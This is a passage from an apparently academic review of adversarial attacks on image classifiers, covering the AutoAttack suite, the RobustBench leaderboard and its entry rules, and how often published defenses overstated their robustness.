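$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest logits. For logits of 8, 5 and 2 it equals −(8 − 5)/(8 − 2) = −0.5. After multiplication by 100 it equals −300/600, which is still −0.5. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change it either. The loss lies between −1 and 0 while the classifier is right and becomes positive once the classifier is wrong.

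The denominator uses the third-highest logit because the second-highest would make the loss useless. For a correctly classified image, the numerator and denominator would be equal, and the loss would be −1 whatever the attacker did.

Switching Auto-PGD from the cross-entropy loss to the DLR loss lowered average accuracy on the 43 models from 54.0% to 48.5%, far more than the automatic step size did. Most of this drop came from a minority of models on which cross-entropy fails badly. On the network of Mądry and colleagues, DLR was slightly weaker, leaving accuracy at 46.0%, compared with 44.6% for cross-entropy.

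AutoAttack uses a targeted form of the loss, which aims at one particular wrong class $t$:

$$\mathrm{DLR}_t(x,y) = -\,\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{(1)} - \tfrac12\,(z_{(3)}+z_{(4)})}.$$

The loss includes the fourth logit because it would otherwise be stuck at −1 whenever the target was the class in third place. Auto-PGD runs nine times with this loss, once for each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes, which on CIFAR-10 are all the wrong classes. Tramèr and colleagues had used the same idea by hand against the error-correcting codes.

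The targeted version was worth the extra time, because it did better than five runs of the untargeted one on 35 of 36 models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and ImageNet. The difference was one to four points for most models and about 12 for a few. An untargeted attack probably pursues whichever wrong class looks closest at the start, and some defenses prevent it from reaching that class.

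### FAB and Square Attack

Both versions of Auto-PGD use gradients to increase a loss within a fixed limit on perturbation size, so they can fail for similar reasons. The other two attacks in the suite work differently.

FAB, short for fast adaptive boundary, looks for the smallest change that fools the classifier, as Foolbox did. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, based it on an estimate of how far the current image is from the decision boundary, where the classifier switches from the correct class $y$ to a wrong class $t$. If the logits changed at a constant rate, the distance in the ℓ∞ norm would be

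$$d_t = \frac{|z_t - z_y|}{\lVert \nabla_x z_t - \nabla_x z_y \rVert_1}.$$

The numerator is the correct class's lead. The denominator is how much of that lead the attacker can remove per unit of change if every colour value moves in the most helpful direction. With a lead of 3 and a rate of 0.5 per unit, the boundary is 6 units away, within a limit of 8. Multiplying the logits by 100 gives 300 divided by 50, which is still 6, so this attack is also unaffected by the scale of the logits.

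FAB then moves slightly past the estimated boundary. At each step it also works out where it would land if it started from the original image, and mixes a little of that point into its move to avoid drifting away from the original. When it finds an image the classifier gets wrong, it goes a tenth of the way back towards the original and starts again from there, so the adversarial examples it finds tend to get closer to the original. FAB has no step size to tune, and one run shows whether the image is robust at every limit.

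The original FAB computes the gradient of every class's logit at every step, which takes too much computation for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. AutoAttack uses a targeted version that handles one wrong class at a time, again for nine classes.

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) introduced a black-box attack of the same name, which uses the classifier's scores but no gradients. The attack first covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, moving each colour value up or down by the full limit. Then it picks a square at a random position and moves each of the three colours inside it to the upper or lower limit, also at random. It keeps the change only if this reduces the correct class's lead. It repeats this step up to 5,000 times with smaller and smaller squares. On a CIFAR-10 image, with AutoAttack's settings, the squares shrink from 29 pixels wide to 4.

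Square patches suit image networks, which usually scan an image with small square filters. A square patch completely fills more of these filters than any other shape of the same area. Square Attack needed 73 tries on average to fool an ordinary ImageNet network with squares, compared with 339 when it changed the same number of pixels scattered at random.

Square Attack doesn't use gradients, so a vanishing gradient can't stall it. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested it on logit squeezing, a defense that other researchers had already broken by restarting PGD thousands of times. On MNIST, one run of PGD left accuracy at 70.6%, and 10,000 restarts reduced it to 5.0%. A single run of Square Attack with up to 20,000 tries reduced it to 2.6%.

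### Running the four together

AutoAttack runs Auto-PGD with cross-entropy first, followed by Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss, FAB and Square Attack. Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. Skipping the broken images saves time and doesn't affect the result, because an image counts as robust only if it survives all four attacks. A robust image goes through 1,900 gradient-based steps and up to 5,000 Square Attack queries.

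Combining different attacks helps in two ways. When one attack fails completely on a model, another usually succeeds. On one version of the ensemble diversity defense, Square Attack left 88.6% accuracy, but targeted Auto-PGD left 0.01%. Even when two attacks do about equally well, they may fool the model on different images. Against bilateral adversarial training, targeted Auto-PGD left 29.7% accuracy and FAB left 29.1%, but the whole suite left 26.9%.

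On many models, though, the last two attacks, FAB and Square Attack, contribute almost nothing. *Less is More?* (Melis, Scionis and colleagues, 2025) switched parts of AutoAttack on and off and counted how many of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images each combination broke. On one well-trained model, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy broke 286 images, and adding the targeted version raised this to 322. Adding FAB and Square Attack broke no more images but increased the running time from about 9 minutes to 41. Two other sound models gave similar results. On a fourth model, whose defense obfuscates gradients, Square Attack raised the number from 756 to 865.

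Melis and colleagues recommend using only the two Auto-PGD attacks on ordinary robust models, and the full suite only when the evaluator suspects gradient obfuscation. This is reasonable for comparing many models trained in a familiar way. It seems unwise for a new defense, because researchers who overclaimed robustness usually did not suspect gradient obfuscation.

### Forty-nine deterministic models

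Most of the models Croce and Hein tested were deterministic, meaning they always give the same answer for the same image. These 49 models were trained for MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. The threat model for 43 of them was an ℓ∞ limit. The other six had an ℓ2 limit, which caps the straight-line distance between the original and changed images.

AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one of the 49 models. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. The exception was local linearization, which had a reported robust accuracy of 52.81% and scored 52.84% under AutoAttack. The defense's inventors had tested it with 180 restarts of 200 steps each, which takes many times more computation than AutoAttack.

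The average drop over the 49 models was about 10.6 points, but the median was 3.9. A typical paper overstated its model's robustness by a few points, while 13 of the models had far larger errors that pulled up the average. Of those 13 models, 11 came from accepted papers.

The table shows eight of the CIFAR-10 models, all with a limit of 8/255. Each number is the percentage of test images that the model still classified correctly.

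| Defense | Reported | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with extra unlabelled images | 62.5 | 61.74 | 59.54 | 60.12 | 66.63 | 59.53 |
| Local linearization | 52.81 | 55.70 | 52.85 | 53.28 | 60.01 | 52.84 |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 47.04 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
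| New loss function with adversarial training | 55.0 | 57.07 | 43.50 | 44.06 | 49.73 | 43.48 |
| Adversarial interpolation training | 68.7 | 71.40 | 37.54 | 38.99 | 66.88 | 36.45 |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 66.9 | 69.62 | 29.73 | 29.10 | 66.77 | 26.93 |
| Restricted hidden space | 32.32 | 8.16 | 1.13 | 0.71 | 33.91 | 0.28 |
| New loss function alone | 31.4 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |

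These corrections changed the ranking of the defenses. Adversarial interpolation training and bilateral adversarial training had the two highest reported figures among the models that Croce and Hein tested at this limit. After the re-evaluation, both fell below the 2017 method of Mądry and colleagues, which their reported figures had exceeded by about 20 points. Anyone who had chosen a defense to build on by its published figure would probably have chosen one of the weaker ones. The best models after the re-evaluation were all variations on adversarial training, and additional training data had brought a real improvement.

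The individual results also show why a better-tuned PGD would not have been enough. Used alone, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy gave a lower robust accuracy than originally reported for only 21 of the 49 models, compared with 39 for FAB and 45 for Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss. Square Attack gave a lower figure for only 17, but these included all nine MNIST models, and it was the strongest attack or tied for strongest on each of them.

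### A sound defense and a broken one

The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues shows how a sound defense performs under AutoAttack. Croce and Hein listed its reported accuracy as 47.04% and measured 44.04%, three points lower. The three gradient-based attacks each left accuracy between 44.2% and 44.8%, despite using different losses and search methods. Square Attack, which has less information about the network, was less effective.

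The last row of the table is very different. Pang and colleagues had trained this network with a new loss function in place of cross-entropy and reported 31.4% accuracy under attack. AutoAttack reduced this to 0.00%, but Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left 89.48%, barely below the network's 93.52% accuracy on unaltered images. Square Attack, a black-box attack, left 35.82%. When a black-box attack does far better than a white-box one, it is a standard sign of gradient masking.

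In the FAB paper, Croce and Hein found that ordinary PGD with cross-entropy left this network with 90.2% accuracy. When they divided all the logits by a million, which doesn't change the classifier's decisions, the same attack left 12.9%, and a larger step size lowered that to 2.5%. The network's apparent robustness therefore came almost entirely from the size of its logits, as in the example with 800, 500 and 200. FAB left 0.3% without rescaling or tuning.

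Pang and colleagues knew that cross-entropy was the wrong loss for attacking their network, so they got their 31.4% by running PGD with the new loss they had trained it on. This adapted attack brought them much closer to the truth than a standard PGD from a library would have, but they still overclaimed by 31 points. AutoAttack did better without any knowledge of the defense because two of its attacks don't depend on the scale of the logits.

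They had also combined the new loss with adversarial training and reported 55.0% robust accuracy. AutoAttack reduced this to 43.48%, about the same as for the network of Mądry and colleagues. The comparison is rough because the two networks have different architectures, but it doesn't suggest that the new loss made adversarial training more robust.

### Randomized defenses

Croce and Hein modified the suite for defenses that use randomness, since a single gradient or answer from such a model may be unrepresentative. Auto-PGD averages the gradient over 20 computations at each step, using the EOT method of Athalye and colleagues. Square Attack keeps a change only if it helps on average over 20 runs of the model. Croce and Hein left out FAB because it stops at the decision boundary, where a slight variation in the model can undo the attack.

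Croce and Hein report nine results on such defenses, and AutoAttack gave a lower figure than the original paper every time. The difference was more than 10 points in seven cases and more than 25 in three. The nine results cover only three defenses, because six of them come from a single paper that tested three versions of a model at two limits each. Croce and Hein had to estimate the reported figures for these six because the paper gave its results at other limits.

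One of the three is ME-Net, whose inventors reported 52.8% robust accuracy for its adversarially trained version. Tramèr and colleagues reduced that to 32% with an attack designed by hand, and AutoAttack reduced it to 26.3% on 1,000 test images. The two evaluations may have used different images, but the standard suite evidently did at least as well as the experts, because it already included their main correction, averaging over the random draws.

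The modified suite is less automatic than the standard one because the user has to know that the defense is randomized and choose the right version of AutoAttack.

### How much the results can bear

Croce and Hein tested models that were public or that their authors sent, and retrained a few with the authors' code. Several authors didn't reply or could not supply a model or code. The 49 models are therefore not a random sample of published defenses, and the share with large drops in measured robustness, 13 out of 49, may not match the share in the field as a whole. It is probably too low if authors with weak defenses are less willing to share them. Two of the 13 are models that Croce and Hein retrained, which may be less robust than the originals.

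Some of the reported figures came from only part of the test set, whereas AutoAttack usually ran on all of it. An accuracy near 50% measured on 1,000 images has a margin of error of about three points either way, so a drop of two or three points for a single model could be partly due to chance. But chance can't explain why 48 of 49 figures fell, or why 13 fell by more than 10 points.

Croce and Hein chose the targeted versions of Auto-PGD and FAB after comparing them with the untargeted versions on many of the same models used in the re-evaluation. The suite's success on these models may therefore overstate how well it will do on later defenses. This does not invalidate any of the corrections, since an adversarial example is valid however the attacker found it.

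One of the MNIST models was trained so that its robustness could be proved, which makes it possible to check how close AutoAttack came to the true robust accuracy. The proofs covered 93.32% of the test images, and the model's accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%, so the true figure is between the two. The original paper reported 96.38% using a weaker attack. AutoAttack's error here is at most 0.64 percentage points, but networks that are easy to verify may also be easier to attack.

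The remaining error in AutoAttack's estimate was larger for k-Winners-Take-All, a network that keeps only the largest values in each layer. AutoAttack left it with 18.5% accuracy, and a longer run of Square Attack then left 8.0% on a sample of 500 images.

Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as the minimal test for any new defense, not as the ultimate attack. They recommended always running it because it requires fairly little computation and no tuning. This position is easier to defend than a claim that the suite measures robustness accurately, and it leaves room for the adaptive attacks that Tramèr and colleagues consider impossible to automate.

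AutoAttack's developers added automatic checks in September 2021 for models that the standard version might not suit, according to the project's notes as copied by Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software. Other researchers questioned whether the four attacks were the best combination, and *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes a method that builds the ensemble automatically from the same kinds of attack.

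## RobustBench and the record of its leaderboard

RobustBench began as a list of AutoAttack results. RobustML had relied on volunteers alone, and too few contributed. Croce and colleagues therefore run AutoAttack on every classifier first, and volunteers can then submit results from stronger attacks. The largest ranking uses CIFAR-10 with the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. Others cover CIFAR-100, ImageNet, an ℓ2 limit, and ordinary image corruptions such as fog.

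### Which models can enter

A fixed suite is reliable only for some kinds of classifier, so Croce and colleagues restricted what people could submit.

To be listed on RobustBench, a model must generally have non-zero gradients with respect to the image. If a rounding step makes the gradient zero, three of AutoAttack's four attacks can't update the image, and Croce and colleagues consider gradient-free attacks less effective. BPDA can recover a useful gradient, but someone has to choose a suitable approximation for each defense, which is hard to standardize. The rule excludes thermometer encoding and the image transformations that Athalye and colleagues broke in 2018. Croce and colleagues knew of no competitive defense that relied only on zero gradients, so they presumably thought the rule excluded little of value.

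The model must also be deterministic. If a randomized model classifies an attacked image correctly on seven runs out of ten, it's unclear whether that image counts as robust, so robust accuracy needs a different definition. Randomness also makes the gradients noisier, and averaging over many draws doesn't always fix this. ME-Net, which drops random pixels, is therefore excluded, even though AutoAttack has a version for randomized defenses. Croce and colleagues accept that randomness can improve robustness and that some robustness proofs depend on it.

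RobustBench also excludes models that run an optimization loop while classifying an image. Defense-GAN, for example, searches for an artificial image that closely resembles the input and classifies that instead. An attacker would have to compute a gradient through the whole search, which is very difficult or takes an extremely large amount of computation. Testing defenses like this usually requires an attack with hand-written loss functions.

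Finally, a public paper must describe the method, and its authors must give the maintainers the checkpoint (the file containing the trained network's weights), though they don't have to release it publicly. Authors who don't share the checkpoint can get a temporary entry by running AutoAttack themselves, but the maintainers mark the result as unverified and may remove it later. These rules keep out secret methods and, in the long run, results that nobody else can check.

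These rules would exclude thermometer encoding and random resizing, which had two of the largest overclaims found in 2018. Even a perfect record on RobustBench would therefore be little evidence that people who invent such defenses now report accurate figures. Croce and colleagues concede that the rules could discourage research on the excluded kinds of defense, but they preferred a reliable ranking to an open one and promised to relax the rules once reliable standard tests exist.

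### Re-running, the best known figure and the warning flag

The maintainers run AutoAttack on each submitted model independently of its authors. The test took 11.8 hours on a single graphics processor for one large CIFAR-10 network. The maintainers also tested four models with four random seeds each. The standard deviation of the results was below 0.02 percentage points for every model, so two people who run the suite on the same model should get almost the same result.

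The leaderboard has one column for AutoAttack accuracy and another for best known robust accuracy, which also reflects any other evaluation the maintainers have accepted. The second column determines the ranking, so a successful new attack can move a model down years after publication.

Croce and colleagues also made new attacks easier to test. Their Model Zoo held more than 80 trained networks when they described it, and a user can load any of them with two lines of code. Researchers had commonly tested new attacks on only two well-known defenses, one of them the network of Mądry and colleagues. The best and second-best attacks listed for that network differed by only 0.03 points, so testing on it could hardly show whether a new attack was an improvement. Some attacks may also have been tuned too closely to these two defenses.

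The warning flag is based on a standard sign of gradient masking, a black-box attack that does better than white-box ones. AutoAttack prints a warning if Square Attack, which runs after the gradient-based attacks, lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points. On the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, this means fooling the classifier on more than 20 images that the other attacks missed. The maintainers then mark the entry as potentially unreliable, run further attacks themselves and invite others to do the same.

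### k-Winners-Take-All

Croce and colleagues introduced the flag because of k-Winners-Take-All, a defense in which the network keeps only the largest values in a layer. A tiny change to the image can alter which values it keeps and make the output jump, so the gradient is a poor guide for an attacker. Xiao and colleagues, who invented the defense, reported 52.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

AutoAttack reduced this to 18.50%. Square Attack caused more than ten points of the drop after the white-box attacks had finished, which suggested that the gradients were misleading and that 18.50% was still too high.

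The maintainers then ran Square Attack 30 times instead of once. Each run uses different random squares, so one may succeed where another fails. If each run had a 10% chance of succeeding on a particular image, 30 independent runs would have a 96% chance of succeeding at least once. The repeated attack reduced accuracy to 7.40%, which the leaderboard lists as the best known figure, although an appendix to the paper by Croce and colleagues lists 7.15%.

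The original claim was 45 points above 7.40%, and AutoAttack had exposed about 34 points of that overclaim without any adjustment. Even 7.40% may be too high, because RobustBench also cites an adaptive evaluation by Tramèr and colleagues that reduced another network with this defense to 0.16% accuracy under attack. That network had a different architecture and was adversarially trained, so its result can't replace the figure for the original model.

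The system worked well here partly because Square Attack happened to succeed. A defense that stops both the gradient-based attacks and Square Attack would not trigger the warning.

### The gap by year

Croce and colleagues compared reported with measured accuracy on CIFAR-10 and found that several published defenses were much less robust than reported. The overestimates were smaller for 13 CIFAR-10 models with an ℓ2 limit and for 12 CIFAR-100 models, and none of these had zero robust accuracy. Much of the work on CIFAR-100 was more recent, so the smaller overestimates might be an early sign of improvement, but the samples are small.

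Comparing reported accuracy with measured accuracy stops being informative once authors run AutoAttack themselves. Suppose a defense has a true robust accuracy of 40% but masks its gradients in a way that defeats all four attacks. Its authors run the suite and report 70%, the maintainers repeat the test and also get 70%, and the gap is zero. For recent models, the gap between AutoAttack accuracy and best known accuracy is a better measure because it can reveal errors in the suite itself.

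The table groups the 98 defended CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench in April 2026 by year of publication. The third column counts models that scored lower under some other evaluation than under AutoAttack. The last two columns use best known robust accuracy.

| Year | Models | Lower figure than AutoAttack's | Largest gap (points) | Most robust model | Least robust model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 44.04% | 44.04% |
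| 2019 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 59.53% | 0.28% |
| 2020 | 25 | 5 | 11.10 | 65.87% | 0.00% |
| 2021 | 23 | 8 | 7.08 | 66.56% | 40.41% |
| 2022 | 17 | 0 | 0 | 65.79% | 51.06% |
| 2023 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 71.07% | 63.89% |
| 2024 | 10 | 3 | 3.14 | 73.71% | 57.09% |

For 82 of the 98 models, AutoAttack's figure and the best known figure are identical. This is weaker evidence for AutoAttack than it seems, because the best known figure is AutoAttack's own until someone submits a lower one. Some of the 82 models have probably withstood further attacks, while others may never have faced any. The zeros for 2019 mean only that AutoAttack had already exposed the overclaims, not that authors reported accurate figures that year.

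Twelve of the 16 models with a gap have one because their own papers tested them more thoroughly than the leaderboard required. Eleven of these come from three papers that combined AutoAttack with MultiTargeted, an attack that aims at each wrong class separately, and reported figures 0.01 to 0.13 points lower than AutoAttack's. The top three models in 2021 were all in this group, with gaps of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.06 points. Differences this small are close to the random variation between runs of AutoAttack, so the suite and the stronger evaluation gave essentially the same results. The twelfth model, MixedNUTS, combines an ordinary network with a robust one. Its paper adapted AutoAttack to the model and reported a figure 0.37 points lower.

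Later attacks on CIFAR-100 gave similar results. According to RobustBench, a 2024 attack called MALT lowered the best known accuracy of the top model from 42.67% to 42.66%, and that of another model from 38.83% to 38.77%. For ordinary adversarially trained networks, AutoAttack seems to find nearly as many adversarial examples as stronger attacks can.

The figures in the column for the least robust model rise sharply after 2020. Of the 44 models from 2018 to 2020, 12 have a best known robust accuracy below 40%, and four of these are below 2%, which means the defense essentially failed. None of the 54 later models is below 40%. A low figure isn't always a sign of overclaiming. One of the 12 has 32.64%, but a mathematical proof guarantees its robustness on 32.24% of the test images, so its figure is nearly exact.

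This is what one would expect if AutoAttack had stopped authors from publishing worthless defenses, but it could also result from how models reached the leaderboard. Many early entries came from the re-evaluation by Croce and Hein, who sought out published defenses and tested them whether or not the results were flattering. Later authors could run AutoAttack first and submit only if they liked the result. Authors whose defense collapsed might have abandoned it, or published it with a weaker test and stayed off the leaderboard. The ranking doesn't show which of these happened.

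### Four additions that seemed to help

The remaining gaps on CIFAR-10 are larger. They occur for k-Winners-Take-All and for three models that add a component to an existing adversarially trained network. The CIFAR-100 leaderboard includes a similar model. Of the four models with added components, one adds a block that solves a differential equation, and the other three add MeanSparse, an operation that removes small variations inside the network.

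Because the original networks are on the leaderboard too, it is possible to see what each addition achieved. All figures are robust accuracies in percent:

| Addition | Original network, best known | With addition, AutoAttack | With addition, best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential-equation block, 2021 (CIFAR-10) | 66.56 | 71.28 | 64.20 |
| MeanSparse on a 2024 network (CIFAR-10) | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
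| MeanSparse on a 2023 network (CIFAR-10) | 71.07 | 72.08 | 68.94 |
| MeanSparse on a 2023 network (CIFAR-100) | 42.66 | 44.78 | 42.25 |

In the best known figures, all four additions left the network slightly less robust than before, although under AutoAttack alone each appeared to improve robustness, by between 1.0 and 4.7 points. The smallest losses, 0.4 and 0.6 points, may not mean much, because evaluators ran extra attacks on the modified networks.

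The attacks that lowered these figures were fairly simple. For the differential-equation block, the evaluators ran Auto-PGD on the original network and tried the resulting images on the modified one. These images fooled the modified network where white-box attacks had failed, which again points to gradient masking. For MeanSparse, they ran both versions of Auto-PGD with BPDA.

These errors are much smaller than the worst of 2018, but they still matter for the ranking, because neighbouring models often differ by less than a percentage point. The MeanSparse version of the 2024 network would lead the CIFAR-10 leaderboard if models were ranked by AutoAttack accuracy, but it is second by best known accuracy, behind the network it was meant to improve.

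The warning flag caught only some of these problems. In April 2026 it marked two CIFAR-10 models, k-Winners-Take-All and the one with the differential-equation block, which have the two largest gaps. Neither MeanSparse model has a flag, even though their AutoAttack figures were 2.18 and 3.14 points too high. Another 31 models have the status "Unknown", and all but one are from 2020 or earlier. An entry without a flag has passed one useful test for gradient masking, but that test doesn't replace an adaptive attack.

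### What the ranking leaves out

The CIFAR-10 leader in 2026 is a 2024 network adversarially trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. Its robust accuracy of 73.71% is about seven points above the best figure in 2021. No model on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard is from later than 2024, which *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) also noted in July 2026. The leaderboard therefore provides no evidence about whether overclaiming rose or fell in 2025 and 2026.

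Bunzel mainly studied how much accuracy robust models lose on unaltered images. He compared 186 models from four RobustBench rankings with ordinary classifiers. On CIFAR-10 with the 8/255 limit, the robust models classified 87.49% of unaltered images correctly on average, while the best ordinary model reached 99.50%. When he compared each robust model with an ordinary network of the same or a similar architecture, the average difference shrank from 12.0 points to 7.6. On CIFAR-100, the average difference was 17.5 points even with matched architectures.

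The CIFAR-10 leader classifies 93.68% of unaltered images correctly, and how much accuracy it gives up for robustness depends heavily on the model it is compared with. It makes more than 12 times as many mistakes as Bunzel's best ordinary model. But RobustBench lists one normally trained network, ranked last because its robust accuracy is zero, that gets 94.78% of unaltered images right, only about one point more than the leader. Two robust models that combine several networks do slightly better than that network. Bunzel's comparison by architecture is probably fairer than either of these comparisons, though about half of its matches are approximate and the ordinary accuracies come from sources with different training methods.

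Bunzel also calls the MeanSparse network the most robust CIFAR-10 model because he ranks models by AutoAttack accuracy, which is 75.28% for this network. The corrected figure, 73.10%, is in the next column of the leaderboard. A public correction doesn't stop researchers from repeating the higher number, even when they take it from the same table.

Lorenz and colleagues objected in 2021 that robustness on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255 is a poor proxy for robustness in practice. An example in RobustBench's own instructions supports them. Croce and colleagues tested four models on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog. The normally trained network classified 74.4% correctly, while the three adversarially trained ones classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. Fog is an unfavourable case for adversarial training, which Croce and colleagues say helps on average across kinds of corruption.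 In their paper, they also found that models with higher robust accuracy tended to classify images from other, similar datasets better.

The RobustBench paper states that a good result does not guarantee that a model is safe in real use, and that robustness to small pixel changes is necessary but not sufficient. The threat model can be realistic when an attacker uploads a digital file directly, but attacks on physical objects usually look very different. The objection by Lorenz and colleagues is therefore mainly about how people use the figures. A robust accuracy of 73.71% can be correct for changes of at most 8/255 and still poorly predict how a roadside camera would perform.

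## What defense papers report before and after the suites

The leaderboard lists how robust the submitted models were, but it gives little information about the tests authors ran in their own papers. Tramèr and colleagues estimated that the share of defenses tested with an adaptive attack rose from close to zero in 2017 to one third in 2018 and nearly all by early 2020. AutoAttack appeared in March 2020, so it can't explain the rise.

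This estimate rests on very few papers. For 2017 and 2018, Tramèr and colleagues cite re-evaluations of ten detectors and nine conference defenses, so "one third" probably means three papers. The last figure seems to be based largely on the thirteen defenses they evaluated themselves, which they chose to illustrate different ideas. Chance in sampling is unlikely to explain such a steep rise, but the exact shares are unreliable.

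The estimate also counts any adaptive attack, good or bad. Authors in 2020 were running a different kind of test, but the failure of all thirteen defenses showed that their robustness figures were still too high.

### No count of attacks by year

A better answer would need a count of the attacks in defense papers, by year and venue. Nobody seems to have published one for image classifiers, although similar counts exist for related topics. For example, *SoK: The Last Line of Defense* (2025) sorts well over a hundred papers on backdoor defenses, which deal with models that an attacker has tampered with during training, by year and conference and compares the measures they use.

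Reviews of adversarial examples offer little data on how authors test defenses. In *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*, Akhtar, Mian and colleagues (2021) chart the number of papers per year and count more than 3,000 since their previous survey, which covered work up to 2018. *SoK: Analyzing Adversarial Examples* (2024) gathered 83 papers from 2022 onwards and found that none used information about a defense, but it was studying attacks. Talluri's review of the literature on evaluation, in *Auto-ART* (2026), draws on only nine sources. Talluri also writes that Croce and Hein found overestimates above 10 points "in most cases", but they found them for 13 of 49 deterministic models.

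The papers below can show the range of practice, but not how common each practice was, because they were chosen only for describing their attacks clearly.

Evaluations already varied widely in 2019, from 180 restarts of PGD for local linearization to ten-step attacks for ensemble diversity. AutoAttack then spread quickly, and by October 2020 *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020) described PGD and AutoAttack as the two common ways to evaluate a model. *Adversarial Attacks are Reversible with Natural Supervision* (2021), a defense paper, lists FGSM, PGD, BIM, Carlini and Wagner's attack, AutoAttack and an attack designed for the defense itself. BIM adds little variety to this list because it is PGD without the random start.

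Some papers also kept using older attacks after the suites appeared. *How many perturbations break this model?* (2022) still names PGD and Carlini and Wagner's attack as the two standard white-box attacks, describes AutoAttack as a recent improvement, and uses PGD for its own experiments. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of image classifiers in general, combines FGSM and PGD for its main robustness test and puts AutoAttack in an appendix for comparison. This small set of papers includes no defense paper from 2022, so it can't show whether PGD alone remained acceptable for a new defense.

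### The 2019 checklist

Carlini and colleagues published their advice in February 2019 with a checklist for authors, reviewers and readers. They included each item because following it would have exposed the flaw in several evaluations that later failed.

The first group of items covers errors that can completely invalidate a claim. Authors should state a precise threat model, attack the whole defense adaptively, release the code and trained model, and report accuracy on unaltered images. They should also plot the attack's success rate against the size of the allowed change, increasing that size until the attack succeeds on every image.

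The next group covers pitfalls that apply to many defenses:

- Try at least one gradient-free attack and one that sees only the predicted class.
- Make adversarial examples on a similar network and try them on the defended one (a transfer attack).
- Average over any randomness, and consider BPDA for operations without a useful gradient.
- Double the number of steps and check that the attack doesn't break more images.

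Ensemble diversity would very probably have failed the last check, because its accuracy kept falling as Tramèr and colleagues added attack steps. The final group is for special cases. Its suggestions include trying at least 10,000 random changes per image and testing any new attack on defenses already known to be broken.

Carlini and colleagues use the first item on their list to tell authors not to follow the list mindlessly. They call the items "neither necessary nor sufficient". They expected some worthless defenses to satisfy every recommendation, and they noted that the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, one of the strongest defenses known, did not satisfy them all.

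#### Did authors use it?

In *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2022), Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues wrote that authors had mostly neglected such guidelines because they are hard to apply. As evidence, they cited thirteen defenses that they said came out after the guidelines and that Tramèr and colleagues broke. But Tramèr and colleagues date one of them, the sparse Fourier transform defense, to 2018, before the guidelines.

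Tramèr and colleagues had drawn a more favourable conclusion from the same thirteen papers. They credited guidelines and other community efforts with a "noticeably positive impact", because nearly all the authors had at least tried an adaptive attack. Carlini co-wrote the checklist and both assessments.

In the individual cases, researchers seem more likely to have misapplied the guidelines than ignored them. The inventors of the error-correcting defense tested large perturbation limits, as the checklist recommends, but mistook a clear warning sign for evidence that their gradients were sound. Croce and Hein saw the guidelines misapplied in other papers, though they didn't count how many researchers had tried to follow them. They also reported that most papers relied solely on PGD or on weaker versions such as FGSM. This is hard to reconcile with nearly universal adaptive testing, unless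 many of the adaptive attacks were only slight variations on PGD.

Croce and Hein's results allow a rough check of whether claims became more accurate after the checklist. They tested 27 deterministic CIFAR-10 models from papers dated 2019 or 2020, all with an ℓ∞ limit of about 8/255:

| Date of paper | Models | Median drop under AutoAttack (points) | Drops above 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 18 | 3.1 | 4 |
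| 2020 | 9 | 15.2 | 6 |

The 2020 papers had more time to take the checklist into account, yet their claims were further from the truth. The groups are small and not random samples, and the 2020 group contains several unusual defenses, so the comparison can't show that evaluation got worse. But it gives no sign that the checklist reduced overclaiming in its first year.

### Competing explanations

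Authors began routinely testing their defenses with adaptive attacks before 2020, and many adopted AutoAttack after 2020. The suite could have caused only the later change, and several other developments may have contributed to either change.

#### Embarrassing re-evaluations

If authors adopted adaptive testing because they feared public failure, it should have spread soon after the first re-evaluations, before there was a checklist. The timing is consistent with this, because the checklist appeared too late to explain the rise to one third in 2018, although it may have helped afterwards. Athalye and colleagues already wrote in 2018 that every defense proposal needs an attempt at an adaptive attack, designed after the defense is final. They compared this to the last test of an ordinary model on data that its developers haven't used.

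Graph neural networks offer a comparison with image classifiers. They classify items partly by the links between them, such as papers by their citations, and an attacker adds or removes links. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023), Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues categorized 49 defenses from major conferences and journals and found that virtually none had been tested against an adaptive attack. They chose seven before running any experiments, usually the most cited in each category, and designed adaptive attacks for each. All seven defenses were less robust than their papers claimed, and many did worse than an undefended network.

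The image researchers' checklist and failures had been public for years by then, so knowing about another field's mistakes was evidently not enough to change how graph researchers tested their defenses. Perhaps authors change their tests only when someone breaks defenses in their own field. If so, adaptive attacks should have become much more common in graph papers after 2023, and someone could check this by counting the papers that use them.

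#### Reviewers' demands

*Adversarial robustness via stochastic regularization of neural activation sensitivity*, a defense paper from September 2020, calls adaptive evaluation a "mandatory step" before publication, which suggests that its authors expected reviewers to insist on it. If reviewers drove the change, their reports should show requests for adaptive attacks, and later for AutoAttack, before these tests became routine in papers. ICLR publishes its reviews, so these requests could be counted, but nobody seems to have done so. Reviewers also learn what to ask for from re-evaluations, checklists and suites, so these may have changed defense papers through reviewers' demands.

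#### Wider release of code

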